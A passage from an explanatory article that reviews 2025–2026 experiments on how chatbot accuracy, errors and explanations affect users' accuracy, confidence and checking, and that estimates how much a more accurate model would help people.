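These results allow a rough estimate of how much a better model would help. If a chatbot is right with probability *a*, and people respond to each answer as they did in the experiment, their accuracy changes by:

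25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 15 percentage points

The chatbot helps on average if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. Each 10-point rise in its accuracy makes people about 4 points more accurate. That is a little more than in ChatBench, where 5 to 9 of 25 points carried over to users. People get only some of the improvement partly because they didn't always consult the chatbot.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and the chatbot was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the chatbot and 6% with it. In the second, the rates were 44% and 3%.

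In a later experiment without money at stake, access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. When people earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they asked the chatbot a little less often and got 17% right with it instead of 10%. In two further experiments, people with the chatbot also declined to answer more often when money was at stake, but still in only 7% or 8% of cases, compared with about 40% without it.

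The chatbot was wrong by design, so these experiments can't show whether chatbots make people less accurate overall. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, apart from the hardest one, so people would presumably have benefited from trusting them. But the results suggest that people seldom withhold judgement once they have an answer, so a new model that answers "I don't know" instead of inventing something may prevent more errors than its score indicates.

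As models make fewer errors, people may also check them less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People could then bid for the chance to use the tool, and those who used it won 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

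People relied more on the tool when they had seen fewer errors, but the effect was small. If they had expected the success rates they had just seen, the chance to use the tool would have been worth 45 cents at a 10% error rate and 25 cents at 50%. Their bids were only 6 cents higher at the lower error rate, not 20. The experiment measured how much people wanted to use the tool, not how carefully they checked its work.

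If readers check less, they could lose much of the benefit of a factuality gain. Suppose the share of claims that are wrong falls from 10% to 5%, but readers who used to catch half of the wrong claims now catch only a fifth. The share of claims that are wrong and believed then falls from 5% to 4%, a relative reduction of 20% instead of the 50% they would have seen had they kept catching half. If they stop checking altogether, that share stays at 5%.

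*The Decision to Verify* (2026) offers some evidence against such a simple response. Its participants could use both a chatbot and web search, and whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer itself. Some participants checked every answer, while others checked none. Checking may therefore decline slowly as a chatbot's reputation improves, and an hour-long study won't detect that decline. A warmer style also made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong, so an update that makes a chatbot friendlier could offset part of a gain in accuracy.

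People also can't easily see that a new model is better. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians found clear differences in accuracy between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on patients' questions, but ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The study is very small, but its result fits with the fact that users fail to flag many errors.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that showing people relevant passages from a source let them judge an answer faster without making them less accurate. Explanations from a language model did the same, but they also made people more likely to accept the answer, so a link to the right passage is probably a safer aid. For lists and summaries, though, people were slightly less accurate with either aid than when they read the source document.

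### The same tasks with older and newer models

Most of these experiments measure how much a particular chatbot helps or misleads people. To measure how well a gain carries over, researchers have to give people the same tasks with an older and a newer model. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, comes close to this design. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, either alone or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Experts graded the results out of 7.

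On analysis and writing tasks, the models' own answers improved by about half a grade for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged over 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whether the model was weak or strong. Users improved the weaker models' drafts but made the stronger models' drafts worse.

People did work faster with newer models, taking about 8% less time for each year of model progress. They may have stopped once their work seemed good enough, although a grade of 5 or higher doubled their pay, and submitting the best models' answers unchanged would usually have earned that bonus.

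An earlier experiment by the same economist, Merali (2024), had a different result. It gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 models or no model, and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computing power. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. A better draft may be easier to recognize in translation than in a business report, because a translator can compare each sentence with the original. Whether people benefit from a better model therefore seems to depend partly on the task.

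Both experiments measured the overall quality of professional work, not factual accuracy. To test a gain like the one OpenAI announced for GPT-5.5 Instant, researchers could randomly assign people to use either that model or GPT-5.3 Instant, with the same search settings as in ChatGPT. Participants would ask, in their own words, about questions with known answers. The researchers would then grade the accuracy of both the chatbot's replies and what participants believed afterwards.

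Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the new model is 10 points more accurate on these questions and this makes people's final answers 4 points more accurate, as the puzzle experiment suggests. If 40% of people's final answers were wrong with the old model and 36% with the new one, the researchers would need about 2,300 answers for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly four times as many as each group gave in the medical study. The researchers would need fewer answers if they compared models with a larger gap in accuracy.
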